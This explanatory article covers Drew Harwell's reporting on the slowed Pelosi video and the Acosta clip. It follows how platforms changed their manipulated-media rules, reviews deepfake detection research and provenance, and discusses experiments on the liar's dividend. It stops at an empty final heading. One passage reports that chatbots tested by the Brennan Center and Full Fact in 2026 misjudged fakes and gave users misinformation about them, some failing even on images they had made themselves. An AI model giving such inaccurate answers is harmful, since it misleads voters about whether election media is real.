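# Drew Harwell's reporting on manipulated political video and election deepfakes

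## The slowed Pelosi video and how the platforms responded

Drew Harwell is a technology reporter at The Washington Post whose beat includes artificial intelligence. According to Poynter's profile, *Drew Harwell*, he joined the paper in 2014 and won honours in the 2024 Gerald Loeb Awards. Lawfare's *Drew Harwell* lists him as a member of an international team that won a George Polk Award in 2021. In May 2019 he broke the story of a slowed-down video in which Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, seemed to slur her words as if drunk. He later reported researchers' warnings that AI-made video could disrupt American elections.

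The slowed Pelosi video was a cheapfake, which is real footage that someone has made misleading through simple editing, such as cutting it or changing its speed, without using AI. A deepfake is video, audio or an image that someone has made or altered with AI so that a person appears to say or do something they did not. "Manipulated media" covers both. Much of the trouble the platforms had with the Pelosi video, then and later, came from writing their rules with deepfakes in mind.

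### The Acosta clip

Harwell had covered a similar dispute six months earlier. At a White House news conference on 7 November 2018, an intern tried to take the microphone from Jim Acosta, a CNN reporter who was pressing President Trump about a caravan of migrants. Acosta held on, their arms touched, and he said "Pardon me, ma'am." That night the press secretary, Sarah Sanders, announced the suspension of Acosta's press credentials and tweeted a silent clip in which Acosta appears to chop down on the intern's arm. Paul Joseph Watson of Infowars, a conspiracy-theory website, had posted the clip first. Sanders's tweet drew more than 2 million views, according to The Post's article, which the Bangor Daily News (2018) reprinted.

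*The fake video era of US politics has arrived on Twitter* (Newton, 2018) noted that Harwell had written that the footage was doctored. The Post's article was a little more careful, reporting that side-by-side comparisons supported the experts who thought crucial parts of the clip "appear to have been speeded up or altered."

Watson called the charge a "brazen lie." He said he had taken the footage from a GIF that the Daily Wire, a conservative site, had tweeted. A GIF is a silent, looping image file. Tobias (2018) reported in *Fact-checking distorted video Sarah Sanders used to bar a CNN White House reporter* that television runs at 29.97 frames a second and a typical online GIF at 10 to 15. A gesture that lasts a fifth of a second fills six frames on television and two or three in the GIF, so the arm jumps instead of moving smoothly. Dan Voshart, a cinematographer, thought software had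 then blended the remaining frames to fill the gaps, which could make the movement look quicker without anyone intending it.

Others who examined the frames disagreed. Rafael Shimunov, an activist and video editor, overlaid Watson's clip on the original C-SPAN recording and found discrepancies that he did not find with the GIF. He also thought it unlikely that a conversion error would fall on exactly the moment most damaging to Acosta. Shane Raymond of Storyful, a social-media intelligence firm, found repeated frames that exaggerated the arm's movement. Raymond's finding is weaker than it looks, since converting a GIF back into video repeats or blends frames anyway. The discrepancies Shimunov found are harder to attribute to conversion. Tobias, writing for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, could not tell whether anyone had deliberately distorted the clip.

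Jonathan Albright, then research director of Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, told The Post that clips like the slowed Pelosi video were riskier than wholly invented ones, because they contain some truth and viewers will tend to assume they are accurate.

### Making the Pelosi video

On Wednesday 22 May 2019 Pelosi spoke at a conference of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. Trump had just walked out of an infrastructure meeting with her and Senator Chuck Schumer, which she called "very, very, very strange." She said that his refusal to cooperate with congressional investigators amounted to a cover-up. The same day a Facebook page named Politics WatchDog posted an altered clip of about three minutes of the speech, in which she sounds garbled. Harwell's story ran on 23 May. He could not establish who had altered the video.

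Harwell (2019) reported in *‘Sexist’ videos edited to make Nancy Pelosi look drunk go viral* that Post journalists and outside researchers found the clip ran at about 75% of its original speed. Journalists at the news agency AFP got the same figure in their own analysis, according to Gulf Times' *Doctored Pelosi video goes viral*.

At 75% speed, 30 seconds of speech take 40 seconds, and every vowel and pause lasts a third longer. At normal speed, the three-minute clip of Pelosi talking would run only about two and a quarter minutes.

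Slowing a recording also deepens it. Each vibration of the sound takes a third longer, so every frequency falls to three quarters of its old value, and a voice at 200 hertz (vibrations per second) drops to 150. In musical terms an octave is a doubling of frequency and contains twelve semitones, which makes the drop

12 × log₂(0.75) ≈ −4.98,

or about five semitones, the distance from C down to the G below it. A listener who knew Pelosi's voice would probably have noticed.

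Whoever edited the clip seems to have anticipated that slowing it would lower the pitch of Pelosi's voice. Harwell reported that the pitch also appeared to have been altered, possibly to bring it closer to her natural voice. Duke (2019), in *Video Does NOT Show House Speaker Pelosi Drunk As A Skunk*, a fact-check for the site Lead Stories, said the video had been slowed by about 25% "without changing the pitch of her voice." Both accounts describe the same result, because the pitch would have dropped without an adjustment. Editing software can prevent that drop by cutting the sound into very short overlapping slices and spacing them further apart, so that each slice keeps its pitch but the whole lasts longer.

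Stretching a video this way leaves traces. For the PolitiFact article *Viral video of Nancy Pelosi slowed down her speech*, Valverde (2019) sent the Facebook post and C-SPAN's coverage to several specialists. Siwei Lyu, a computer scientist at the University at Albany, found "a clear frequency difference" and signs of stretched audio. Matthew Stamm of Drexel University found duplicate frames, in a number and arrangement that an original recording would be unlikely to have. At 30 frames a second, each second of the original has 30 frames, but the slowed version needs 40 to show the same footage, so ten frames have to appear twice unless the software invents new images.

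The specialists warned Valverde that intent is harder to prove, since poor streaming or encoding can also distort a video. That caution is fair in general, but a bad stream could hardly slow a speech by a quarter and also restore the speaker's pitch. Hany Farid, a digital-forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, told Harwell there was "no question" that the slowing had altered Pelosi's voice. He added that deepfakes were a real threat, but that a fake this crude pointed to a larger one, people's readiness to believe the worst of opponents.

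### How far it spread, and the other Pelosi video

Reported view counts differ mainly because reporters recorded them at different times. The first version of Harwell's story, which TribLive carried on 23 May, gave 1.4 million views for the Politics WatchDog post. By the morning of 24 May, the post had 2.3 million views, with more than 46,000 shares and 25,000 comments, and later that day it passed 2.5 million views. PolitiFact (2019) reported 2.8 million as of 27 May. These counts cover only that post. Other Facebook pages had reposted the clip, and Facebook could not say how many times.

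Much of the later confusion comes from a second video. On the Thursday night, Trump tweeted a clip with the words "PELOSI STAMMERS THROUGH NEWS CONFERENCE." It was a supercut of about 30 seconds of pauses and stumbles from a 21-minute briefing she had given that day, and it had first aired on the Fox Business programme "Lou Dobbs Tonight," as Fortune (2019) reported. The editors had repeated one moment several times but had not altered her voice, which Valverde confirmed by comparing the clip with other footage of the briefing. Pelosi's deputy chief of staff, Drew Hammill, nonetheless called the supercut "doctored" and linked to The Post's report on the slowed videos, which probably made it harder for people to tell the two apart.

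Trump's lawyer Rudolph Giuliani tweeted a link to the slowed clip on Thursday evening and called Pelosi's speech pattern "bizarre." He deleted the tweet within minutes after someone told him about the alteration. "I couldn't tell if it was doctored," he told The Post.

### Three companies, one file

Harwell's follow-up the next day, *Facebook acknowledges Pelosi video is faked but declines to delete it* (2019), is the more useful article for readers interested in policy because he compared how three companies handled the same video.

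YouTube removed the video on Thursday afternoon, saying it broke its policies. Twitter declined to comment, and several tweets with the clip were still up on Friday. Harwell noted that Twitter's rules permitted "inaccurate statements about an elected official" unless they involved election manipulation or voter suppression. Good Morning America reported that Twitter's media policy banned "gratuitous gore" but did not mention deceptively altered video.

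Facebook, where the clip seemed to have found most of its audience, left it up. Because two of its outside fact-checking partners, Lead Stories and PolitiFact, had rated the video false, Facebook downranked it, showing it to fewer people. It also put a small box with links to the fact-checks beside the video and showed a pop-up to anyone who went to share it. Users could still watch, like and share the video as often as they wanted.

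Facebook defended its decision on free-expression grounds, telling The Post that it had no policy requiring posts to be true and that reducing the distribution of "inauthentic content" struck the right balance between open speech and an authentic community. On CNN that night, Facebook vice president Monika Bickert said people should "make their own informed choice about what to believe," according to BuzzFeed News' *Facebook Says It Won't Take Down A Doctored Video Of Nancy Pelosi*. She said Facebook would remove misinformation that could incite violence, but that this video did not fall into that category. She also argued that the labels and press coverage had worked, because people were now discussing the manipulation and no longer believing the video.

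Few of the critics accepted this. Representative David Cicilline demanded that Facebook "fix this now!" Senator Brian Schatz said the company could solve the problem but refused to. Pelosi accused it of "lying to the public," according to Poynter (2019). Poynter also cited the New York Times writer Charlie Warzel, who responded to Bickert's argument by saying that Pelosi's health had been the dominant political story of those days.

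Jason Kint, head of a trade group for online publishers, made the most careful case. He granted that many posts fall into grey areas where people's judgement follows their politics, but said this clip did not. He objected that Facebook was giving it "velocity and reach that it doesn't deserve" by putting it into people's feeds. Facebook treated the clip like a false statement about a politician, and few people want a company to delete all of those. Kint considered it a plain distortion that anyone could check against C-SPAN's recording. His distinction seems right, but it does not settle whether to delete the clip or label it bluntly. Casey Newton of The Verge suggested the label "This video has been distorted to change its meaning."

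Harwell criticized the companies in his own voice, writing that they had shown "little ability — and, in Facebook's case, interest" in limiting falsehoods. His main evidence was that views on the Politics WatchDog page had nearly doubled, to more than 2.5 million, in the 24 hours after The Post alerted Facebook.

That number shows that Facebook did not stop the video, but it is weak evidence about whether downranking works. No fact-checking partner had rated the clip by early Thursday evening, according to the CNN report in FOX6's *Fake 'Drunk Pelosi' videos spread on social media*, so the downranking had not begun for part of those 24 hours. The Post's story also included the Politics WatchDog video, and the news coverage must have sent some people to look at it. Nobody outside Facebook could know how many views the clip would have drawn without downranking, or with faster downranking.

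### The deepfake rule and the 2020 repeat

In January 2020 Facebook banned deepfakes. The ban covered only videos that used AI and made someone appear to say words they had not said, according to Lerman's (2020) Associated Press article, *Video of Pelosi tearing up Trump speech brings renewed attention to ‘cheapfakes’*. The slowed Pelosi clip met neither condition, because its maker needed only ordinary editing software and every word in it was hers.

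A new Pelosi video tested the rule within weeks. Trump tweeted a clip edited to show her repeatedly tearing up his State of the Union speech while he honours guests in the audience. She had torn it up once, after he finished. Facebook and Twitter refused to remove the clip. A Facebook spokesman, Andy Stone, confirmed that the company would have removed it only if it had used more advanced technology and possibly included words she never said. Twitter said it would begin labelling "synthetic and manipulated media" on 5 March.

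On 30 July 2020 a Facebook user posted another slowed clip of Pelosi, this one from a press conference that May, with a caption that included the words "I bet this gets taken down!" The clip passed 2 million views on Facebook, Funke (2020) found, while TikTok removed its copy, which had 37,000 views, under a policy on synthetic media. Twitter and YouTube also removed it after CNN asked about it. Facebook labelled it "partly false" but left it up, according to The Day's *Another fake Pelosi video goes viral on Facebook*. Twitter had left a similar clip up fourteen months earlier, while Facebook's approach had not changed since then.

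### From removal to labels

Facebook's parent company, renamed Meta in 2021, eventually dropped its deepfake ban too. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, pushed for the change in a case about a "cheap fake" of President Biden. The board agreed that the video could stay up under the existing rule but found the rule inconsistent. It recommended that the rule cover audio and what people appear to do as well as say, regardless of how the media was edited. It also told Meta to label manipulated media that broke no other rule instead of removing it. Meta agreed to more labelling and, on the timetable that Mobile World Live reported, stopped removing content solely under its manipulated-video policy in July 2024.

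Two months later, in *Platforms fail to label and remove AI-generated and manipulated election content*, Frances-Wright and Meyer (2024) checked whether platforms were applying labels. They work at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation. They searched Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, X (formerly Twitter) and TikTok for copies of 12 fakes that the press had already widely debunked. They found 154 posts that the platforms had neither removed nor properly labelled, with a total of 51 million impressions. The true total was higher, because Facebook and Instagram gave no impression figures.

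A video of Biden swearing in a cloned voice after he left the presidential race accounts for much of that total, with more than 28 million views in unlabelled posts on X alone. Frances-Wright and Meyer could not calculate a failure rate, because they counted the copies that got through but had no way to count the ones the platforms caught. But these were the easiest cases available, and Google's reverse image search was enough to find many duplicates. Cheapfakes also got through, including an edited photograph of Kamala Harris in a sexually suggestive outfit, which was on all five platforms.

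### The rules in 2026

Meta no longer adds fact-check labels, its main response to the Pelosi video in 2019, to new posts in the United States. The company announced the end of its US fact-checking programme in January 2025 and ended it that April, saying in a statement quoted by Social Media Today that it would "no longer show new fact check labels." Fact-checking continues in other countries, although Meta is testing the replacement in sixteen Latin American countries.

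That replacement is Community Notes, in which volunteers write short notes with a link to a source. A note appears only if contributors who usually disagree with each other both rate it helpful. Meta's *Community Notes*, a page updated in September 2026, states that a note carries no penalty and does not affect how widely people can share the post. So Meta has also ended the downranking that followed a fact-check.

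Indicator, a publication about online deception, examined the Instagram posts that AFP's US bureau had fact-checked since April 2025 and found volunteer-written notes on only 3.0% of them, compared with 20.5% for X's similar programme. Meta replied that its system is new and already labels twice as many posts a day as the old US programme did. Both could be true if the volunteers mostly annotate other posts. In a March 2026 opinion, the Oversight Board advised caution with such notes during elections, but it did not assess how well they had worked in the United States.

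Platforms now have more rules for AI-made material. Meta (2026) attaches an "AI info" label when it detects that an AI tool made something, and requires users to disclose realistic video or audio that was "digitally created or altered." Advertisers must disclose AI in political ads in certain cases. According to Richardson's *How we're supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections* (2026), YouTube requires creators to disclose AI content, has begun labelling some of it automatically, and lets candidates ask it to remove AI imagery of themselves.

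Most of these measures would still miss the 2019 clip. Meta's words "digitally altered" arguably cover a slowed and pitch-corrected speech, but the rule relies on the person posting the video to disclose the change, and the automatic label depends on signs of AI that an ordinary video editor does not leave. On Facebook in the United States, the clip would probably stay up with no limit on its reach, and a note would appear underneath if enough volunteers agreed on one.

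Senator Mark Warner urged platforms to act on manipulated media before the midterms in *Warner Pushes Tech Companies to Take Action Against Deepfakes, Maliciously Manipulated Media* (Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner, 2026). On 17 August 2026, nineteen House members, including Nancy Pelosi, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, objecting to the end of fact-checking and of the downranking that went with it. They asked which policies applied to deepfakes of candidates outside paid advertising, and how long Meta took on average to remove them (Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin, *Meta Election Integrity Letter*, 2026).

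## Detecting altered and AI-made video

Anyone could check the slowed Pelosi video against C-SPAN's recording of the same speech. A deepfake often has no original for comparison, so investigators have to find evidence in the file itself. On 12 June 2019, about three weeks after his Pelosi story, Harwell (2019) reported in *Top AI researchers race to detect ‘deepfake’ videos* that the people who do this work said they were not ready for the 2020 campaign.

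Hany Farid told Harwell "We are outgunned" and estimated that 100 people were working on making synthetic video for every one working on detecting it. Nasir Memon, a computer scientist at New York University who had worked on detection for 15 years, was more pessimistic. He said detection "doesn't work" and might never work on the clips people share on Facebook and WhatsApp. He also saw no money in it. Much of the funding for detection came from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, whose Media Forensics programme began in 2016 and sponsored more than a dozen academic and corporate groups. Matt Turek, who led the programme, hoped detectors would become strong enough to make faking a video more trouble than it was worth for groups with limited resources.

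Farid's ratio sounds like an off-the-cuff estimate, and Harwell gave no count to support it. The two groups also overlapped. Harwell quoted Ohad Fried as the lead researcher on a system that lets an editor change what a speaker appears to say by changing the transcript. A year later, Fried was working with Farid on a detector for that kind of fake.

### Learning how one politician moves

The method Harwell described in most detail came from Farid's group at Berkeley and a team at the University of Southern California. *Protecting World Leaders Against Deep Fakes* (Agarwal, Farid and colleagues, 2019) starts from the idea that people move their faces and heads in characteristic combinations as they talk. Deepfakes tend to break these combinations. In a "face-swap" or "puppet-master" fake, another person's performance drives the politician's face. In a "lip-sync" fake, software redraws the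 mouth in real footage of the politician to fit new audio, so the mouth no longer moves with the rest of the face.

The researchers ran each video through OpenFace2, a free program that measures 17 facial movements in every frame, such as raising the inner brow or dimpling the cheek. They dropped blinking, which did not distinguish people well enough, and added four measurements, for a total of 20: the head's nod, its sideways tilt, the width of the mouth and the gap between the lips.

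Next they cut the footage into overlapping ten-second clips and calculated, for each pair of measurements, how closely the two rise and fall together. They used the Pearson correlation,

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²],

where xᵢ and yᵢ are the two measurements in frame i, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages over the clip. The result is 1 if the two move in perfect step, −1 if one always falls as the other rises, and near 0 if they have no linear relation. Twenty measurements form 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs, so each clip becomes a list of 190 numbers.

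Finally, they trained a one-class support vector machine on genuine clips of one politician. It draws a boundary around those clips and classifies anything outside as fake. Because they trained it only on the real person, the team didn't have to collect examples of every kind of fake, which would have dated quickly. They also avoided training a model to tell Obama from random strangers because it would have accepted nearly all the lip-sync fakes of him, which look far more like Obama than like a stranger.

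*Protecting World Leaders Against Deep Fakes* (2019), in the manuscript the team submitted for review, reports accuracy mostly as "area under the curve" (AUC). This is the chance that the model scores a random genuine clip higher than a random fake one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. For Obama, the average was 0.93 on ten-second clips and 0.98 on longer segments. For Hillary Clinton, Bernie Sanders, Donald Trump and Elizabeth Warren, the averages on ten-second clips ranged from 0.92 to 0.98.

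These scores are good, but a newsroom using the Obama model could wrongly reject many real videos. When the researchers set it to let through only 1% of lip-sync fakes, it recognized just 30% of Obama's genuine ten-second clips and 70% of the longer segments. Cutting the 190 pairs to the best 29 raised the AUC for short lip-sync clips from 0.83 to 0.95. However, the researchers used some of the fakes to choose those 29, so the improvement may be smaller for fakes made in other ways.

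The model's performance also depended on the setting. The researchers had trained it on Obama's weekly addresses, and it still scored 0.91 on other videos in which he spoke to the camera. The score fell to 0.61 on interviews where he looked away from the camera or paused to think. Adding interviews to the training footage raised it to 0.82.

The method takes a lot of video. The team downloaded almost 19 hours of Obama, of which 12.5 were usable, and even for Warren they needed more than four hours to get just over two. Sam Gregory of Witness, a human-rights group that trains people to film abuses, told Harwell that the method would protect top leaders but leave out local politicians and journalists. *Protecting President Zelenskyy against Deep Fakes* (2022) applied the technique to Ukraine's president, for whom hours of footage were easy to find, but likewise called it impractical beyond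 a few such leaders. *Watch Those Words* (2021) described person-specific methods as ineffective against the newest lip-sync tools, which alter only the mouth.

### Why detectors stop working

Makers of deepfakes learn from published research. In 2018 Siwei Lyu, who later examined the Pelosi clip for PolitiFact, helped show that people in many deepfakes hardly blinked, because the software learned faces from photographs, which rarely show people with their eyes shut. Two weeks later a deepfake creator emailed Lyu to say he had solved the problem. Farid faced the same risk with his own tool. He wanted news outlets to have it, but the more widely he shared it, the more likely someone was to study the code and find a way around it.

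Social media and messaging sites compress videos to shrink them, which unintentionally removes the fine detail where the faint flaws left by synthesis tend to be. Agarwal and colleagues found that heavier compression lowered the score of FaceForensics++, a rival detector that looks for flaws in the pixels, from 0.84 to 0.71 on face-swaps. Their own method, using the 29 pairs, scored 0.93 on face-swaps at both qualities, presumably because movements such as a raised eyebrow are still visible in a poor copy.

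Detectors also do worse on fakes unlike those they were trained on. A neural network learns whatever separates the fakes from the real videos in its training set, which may be a quirk of the software that made the fakes. FaceForensics++ was not trained on lip-sync fakes, and it scored 0.50 on them, no better than chance.

The Deepfake Detection Challenge of 2020, a public contest built on more than 100,000 real and faked videos, showed the same weakness on a larger scale. The top entry reached an average precision of 82.56%, but its accuracy fell to 65.18% on videos it had not seen before, according to *Deepfakes and the New AI-Generated Fake Media Creation-Detection Arms Race*, a Scientific American article by the researchers who had found the blinking clue. They warned that even these figures might overstate how well detectors work, because a careful forger can clean up a fake by hand or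 add invisible noise designed to mislead a neural network.

The detector Fried and Farid built the same year had a milder version of the problem. It looked for mouths that stayed open on "B," "M" and "P," sounds that require closed lips. The researchers trained it on Obama, and it caught well over 90% of lip-sync fakes of him but about 81% of those of other people, according to Stanford HAI's *Using AI to Detect Seemingly Perfect Deep-Fake Videos* (2020). Their colleague Maneesh Agrawala expected detection to get worse as the fakes improved.

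### People, detectors and chatbots in 2026

In *Is this real?*, published in January 2026, Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues tested 2,203 students and two detection programs on the same 200 faces, half of them AI-made. The students were right 49% of the time and mistook 69% of the fake faces for real ones. The better program was right 97% of the time.

The result was the opposite for video. Another 1,901 students watched 70 ten-second clips and were right 63% of the time, while the two video detectors were right 49% and 39% of the time. The better detector, FaceForensics, labeled 86% of the genuine videos fake.

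Science News' *AI models spot deepfake images, but people catch fake videos* took its headline from this contrast, but the students caught only half of the fake videos. They outscored the detectors mainly because they recognized three quarters of the real ones. Both video detectors were also old, dating from 2018 or 2019. The clips came from the 2020 challenge, and the researchers deliberately excluded programs trained on that collection. The study is therefore good evidence that detectors still fail on unfamiliar fakes, but it doesn't establish how well the best detectors of 2026 perform.

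Most voters will never use forensic software, but many now ask chatbots whether something is real. Between February and August 2026 the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, used AI tools to make fake election images, video and audio, then asked chatbots whether the fakes were authentic. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that most of the chatbots answered wrongly, even about images they had made themselves. In August, several models also gave the fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) misinformation about fakes and false claims circulating online, in some cases after it had published its own checks of them.

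A California law that took effect on 2 August requires large AI companies to put hidden labels in the images they generate, which should have made the chatbots' task easier. Ahmed's follow-up in October, *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* (2026), found that most chatbots did not check for the labels. This failure is easier to fix than the ones Memon had in mind.

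Professional fact-checkers look for watermarks. In September 2026, two fake images of President Trump kissing a White House aide drew millions of views. Nover and Waldvogel (2026), in *REVEALED*, described for The Post how journalists checked the images with detectors from OpenAI and Google. Each company adds a watermark, a hidden signal, to what its own generator produces, and its detector checks for that signal rather than judging whether a picture looks artificial.

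OpenAI's detector flagged the clearer image, in which the woman has six fingers on one hand. Neither OpenAI's nor Google's detector flagged the blurry one at first, and Google's did so only after the BBC's Shayan Sardarizadeh found another copy. Farid, now at Dartmouth College, suspected that someone had blurred the picture to remove a watermark.

A man whose post of the clear image drew more than 10 million views said he had found the blurry one and brightened it with ChatGPT. If that is true, OpenAI's signal may show only that ChatGPT had processed the picture, and a genuine photograph brightened the same way might carry it too.

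### Provenance

By 2019 some researchers had given up on searching videos for traces of fakery and wanted to record where footage came from as the camera captured it. Harwell called this "a far-off proposal that could take years," because the makers of phones, cameras and websites would all have to agree.

A record of a video's origin and edits is called provenance. Usually, the camera computes a short cryptographic fingerprint of the file and signs it with a secret key, and editing software can add its own signed entries. Anyone can check the signature and recompute the fingerprint, which will not match the signed one if somebody has changed the file without recording it. The industry's main standards body for provenance is the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA).

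A watermark is part of the picture and can survive a screenshot, but a signed record is attached to the file and is lost in a screenshot. As long as most genuine footage has no signed record, a missing one doesn't prove that a video is fake. If C-SPAN had signed its recording of Pelosi's speech, software could have confirmed the original, but the slowed copy would have appeared on Facebook without a record.

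Governments have done much of the recent pushing for labels and detection tools. According to a California Assembly analysis, the state plans to have AI-made content labeled as fake and a good share of real content labeled as real, and to make platforms display both labels. The requirement to label AI-made content is now in force. Mayer Brown's *New Obligations Under the California AI Transparency Act and Companion Chatbot Law* (2025) explains that a 2025 amendment added duties for large platforms and makers of recording devices. In the European Union, 82 signatories of a code of practice have agreed to offer detectors, and all providers had until 2 December 2026 to make their content detectable in some way.

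Compliance was patchy at first. In August 2026, Indicator worked with Witness to examine 13 companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, for its article *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*. Seven appeared to have no dedicated public detector. Only one of the other six had a detector that recognized every test image from its own generator.

Labelling real footage, which the researchers wanted in 2019, seems to be further behind. In *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (The American Prospect, 2026), Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology was still urging campaigns in April to "invest heavily" in marking their authentic videos and images.

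### Were the defenders outgunned?

Researchers were behind the forgers on the problem Farid and Memon described, and they probably still are. No method described here would give a reliable answer for a compressed clip of unknown origin that shows someone with little footage online. Watermarks help only when the forger uses a tool that adds them and nobody removes them. Memon's "may never work" was too broad as a general claim, since Farid's method did work for Obama speaking to a camera, but it has held up well for the Facebook and WhatsApp videos he was talking about.

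The 100-to-1 ratio is a poor guide to the present, though. It depended on the people building generators leaving detection to others, and the law now requires many of them to do it themselves. People have also caught fakes without detection software, as when ordinary users spotted the six fingers in the Trump picture. Stanford HAI's 2020 article mentions a doctored interview with Joe Biden that was exposed when the interviewer noticed someone had changed his question.

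These defences are slow. The Trump images surfaced on a Monday, and Sardarizadeh published his full analysis that Thursday. Detectors can also do little about real footage with a false caption, because the file itself is unaltered. Researchers told Harwell that this was perhaps the most pervasive problem.

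## Dismissing real footage as fake

Someone caught on a genuine recording can claim that it is fake. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron called the benefit of doing so the "liar's dividend" in a 2019 article in the *California Law Review*. They argued that realistic deepfakes make a false denial easier to believe, and that warning the public about deepfakes has the same effect. After reading a dozen articles about deepfakes, a voter who would probably have trusted a real video of a politician taking a bribe has a reason to doubt it.

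*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the liar's dividend as a problem in probability, and a simple version makes the argument easier to follow. Let f be the share of damaging recordings that a voter believes to be fake, and suppose the voter can't tell by looking. Innocent politicians always deny a fake, while guilty ones deny a real recording with probability d. After a denial, the voter should put the chance that the recording is fake at

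f / [f + (1 − f) × d].

If half of guilty politicians deny (d = 0.5), a voter who thinks 2% of such recordings are fake will put the chance that this one is fake at about 4% after a denial. A voter who thinks 20% are fake will put it at 33% after the same denial of the same recording. If every guilty politician denies, the denial carries no information, and the formula gives f again, which is the voter's prior belief about how common fakes are.

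Harwell introduced the term briefly in his June 2019 article on detection. His example was President Trump, who had told people that the "Access Hollywood" video, in which he boasted of assaulting women, was doctored. Trump had apologised for the remarks after The Post revealed the recording in October 2016, which makes his later denial hard to believe. The example shows a politician trying the tactic, but Harwell gave no evidence that it persuaded anyone.

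Harwell also quoted the misinformation researcher Aviv Ovadya, who worried about "reality apathy," in which people find it too much work to establish what is real and go with their existing loyalties. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) describes something similar in Sudan. In March 2024 a news presenter posted a faked recording of the army chief, General al-Burhan. People generally distrusted it, mostly because it clashed with their politics, and the same habit would lead them to reject a real recording that did the same.

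### Mistaken accusations

Harwell's other well-known example from that article, Gabon, doesn't fit the liar's dividend. President Ali Bongo had been out of sight for so long that many people believed he was seriously ill or dead. When a video of him appeared in late 2018, his opponents called it a deepfake, and a week later soldiers attempted a coup, which failed. Harwell listed Gabon among the places where deepfakes had "already made their appearance," but he described only an accusation. Nobody has shown that the video was fake, and Bongo had suffered a stroke, which could explain why he looked strange. His opponents may well have believed their claim.

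In March 2021, prosecutors in Bucks County, Pennsylvania, accused a woman of harassing girls from her daughter's cheerleading gym, partly with a deepfake video of one of them vaping. News outlets around the world repeated the story of the "deepfake cheerleader mom." In May, Harwell reported that the prosecutors could not show the video was fake, although they went ahead with the harassment case.

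The prosecutors were not in the video and had no scandal to escape. They seem to have accepted the deepfake explanation too easily, perhaps because public awareness of deepfakes made it sound plausible by 2021. Chesney and Citron worried that liars would exploit that awareness, but in this case no one was lying. Better forensic work can correct an honest mistake, but it does less about a politician who knows the recording is real and is counting on other people's doubts.

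### Does a false denial work?

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reported the first experimental evidence, from five online surveys of 15,287 American adults in total.

| Date | Respondents | Scandal shown as | Responses compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | 2,503 | Text or video | Silence, two kinds of misinformation claim |
| Spring 2021 | 2,518 | Text | Silence, two kinds of misinformation claim |
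| October 2021 | 2,996 | Text | One misinformation claim, plain denial, apology |
| November 2022 | 4,432 | Text or video | Silence, two kinds of misinformation claim |
| November 2022 | 2,838 | Text | Silence, two kinds of misinformation claim |

The researchers used real scandals in which two Democrats and two Republicans, all out of office by then, had made offensive remarks about subjects such as race and gender. One was Todd Akin, whose comments both parties had condemned, according to *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes* (2024). Some respondents watched a clip of about ten seconds, and others read its transcript.

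Participants then read a response that the researchers had written for the politician. According to Williamson, in *How politicians’ claims of “fake news” undermine political accountability*, one version appealed to general doubt: "you can't know what's true these days with so much misinformation out there." The other blamed opponents who "would say anything to hurt me." When the evidence was a video, the politician called it a deepfake.

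Respondents rated how willing they were to support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician. When the scandal was reported in text, the appeal to doubt raised support by 0.17 standard deviations compared with silence, and blaming opponents raised it by 0.21. A standard deviation measures how widely answers vary, and political psychologists call 0.2 a medium effect. In the February 2021 survey, 44% of those who saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who read a false claim of misinformation. Blaming opponents raised support by 0.28 standard deviations among supporters of the politician's party and by 0.17 even among supporters of the other party.

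The claims mostly failed against video. Neither version had a measurable effect in February 2021. In November 2022, the appeal to doubt again had no measurable effect, but blaming opponents gained the politician 0.14.

In these surveys, it was easier to persuade people to disbelieve a written report than a video, which casts some doubt on the original worry about recordings. In the October 2021 survey, claiming misinformation worked better than apologising by 0.10, but better than a plain denial by only 0.06, a difference that could be chance. Most of the dividend may therefore come from the denial itself, which politicians used in scandals long before deepfakes existed.

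The video result may not last, though. The share of respondents who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% in the first video survey to 8% in the second, and the only successful claim about a video came in the second. That fits Chesney and Citron's argument, but Schiff and colleagues offered other explanations. The second survey ran just after the midterm elections, when partisan feeling was high, and drew its respondents from a different platform. The wording also differed between formats. Listeners have to accept more to believe that someone built a deepfake than to believe that a written story is false.

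It is less clear why the claims worked. When the researchers asked directly whether the politician "really said" the words, belief fell from 44% to about 35%, but answers to their earlier, vaguer questions had mostly shown no change. In the one survey that tested fact-checking, a correction after the denial erased the gain, which was only 0.08. These effects may also be smaller outside a survey, because respondents read the denial right after the scandal and politicians rarely respond that quickly.

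Grohmann, Halle and Appel tested video again in early 2024 for *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (2026). They showed 182 people in Germany, most of them students, a genuine clip of an American state politician slurring through a speech, and asked them to imagine finding it on social media with a claim that the politician was drunk. The politician's supposed reply was either an apology or a false claim that the clip was a deepfake. This was close to the Pelosi story in reverse, since the slurring was real.

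Participants who read the deepfake claim rated the two politicians' leadership at 4.39 and 4.07 out of 7, while those who read the apology rated it at 2.97 and 3.01. Because there was no group in which the politician stayed silent, the deepfake claim may have raised the ratings, or the apology may have lowered them by confirming the damaging story. Doubts about the video explained only 0.20 of the 1.22-point difference, which suggests that harm from the apology accounted for a large part of it.

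The earlier study never compared a deepfake claim with an apology after a video, so the newer study doesn't overturn it. The newer study does suggest that trust in video had become fragile by 2024. On a scale where 4 meant undecided and 7 meant manipulated, viewers of one clip averaged 4.09 even after the politician had apologised for it. The average after the deepfake claim was 5.21.

### Denials in the 2024 and 2026 campaigns

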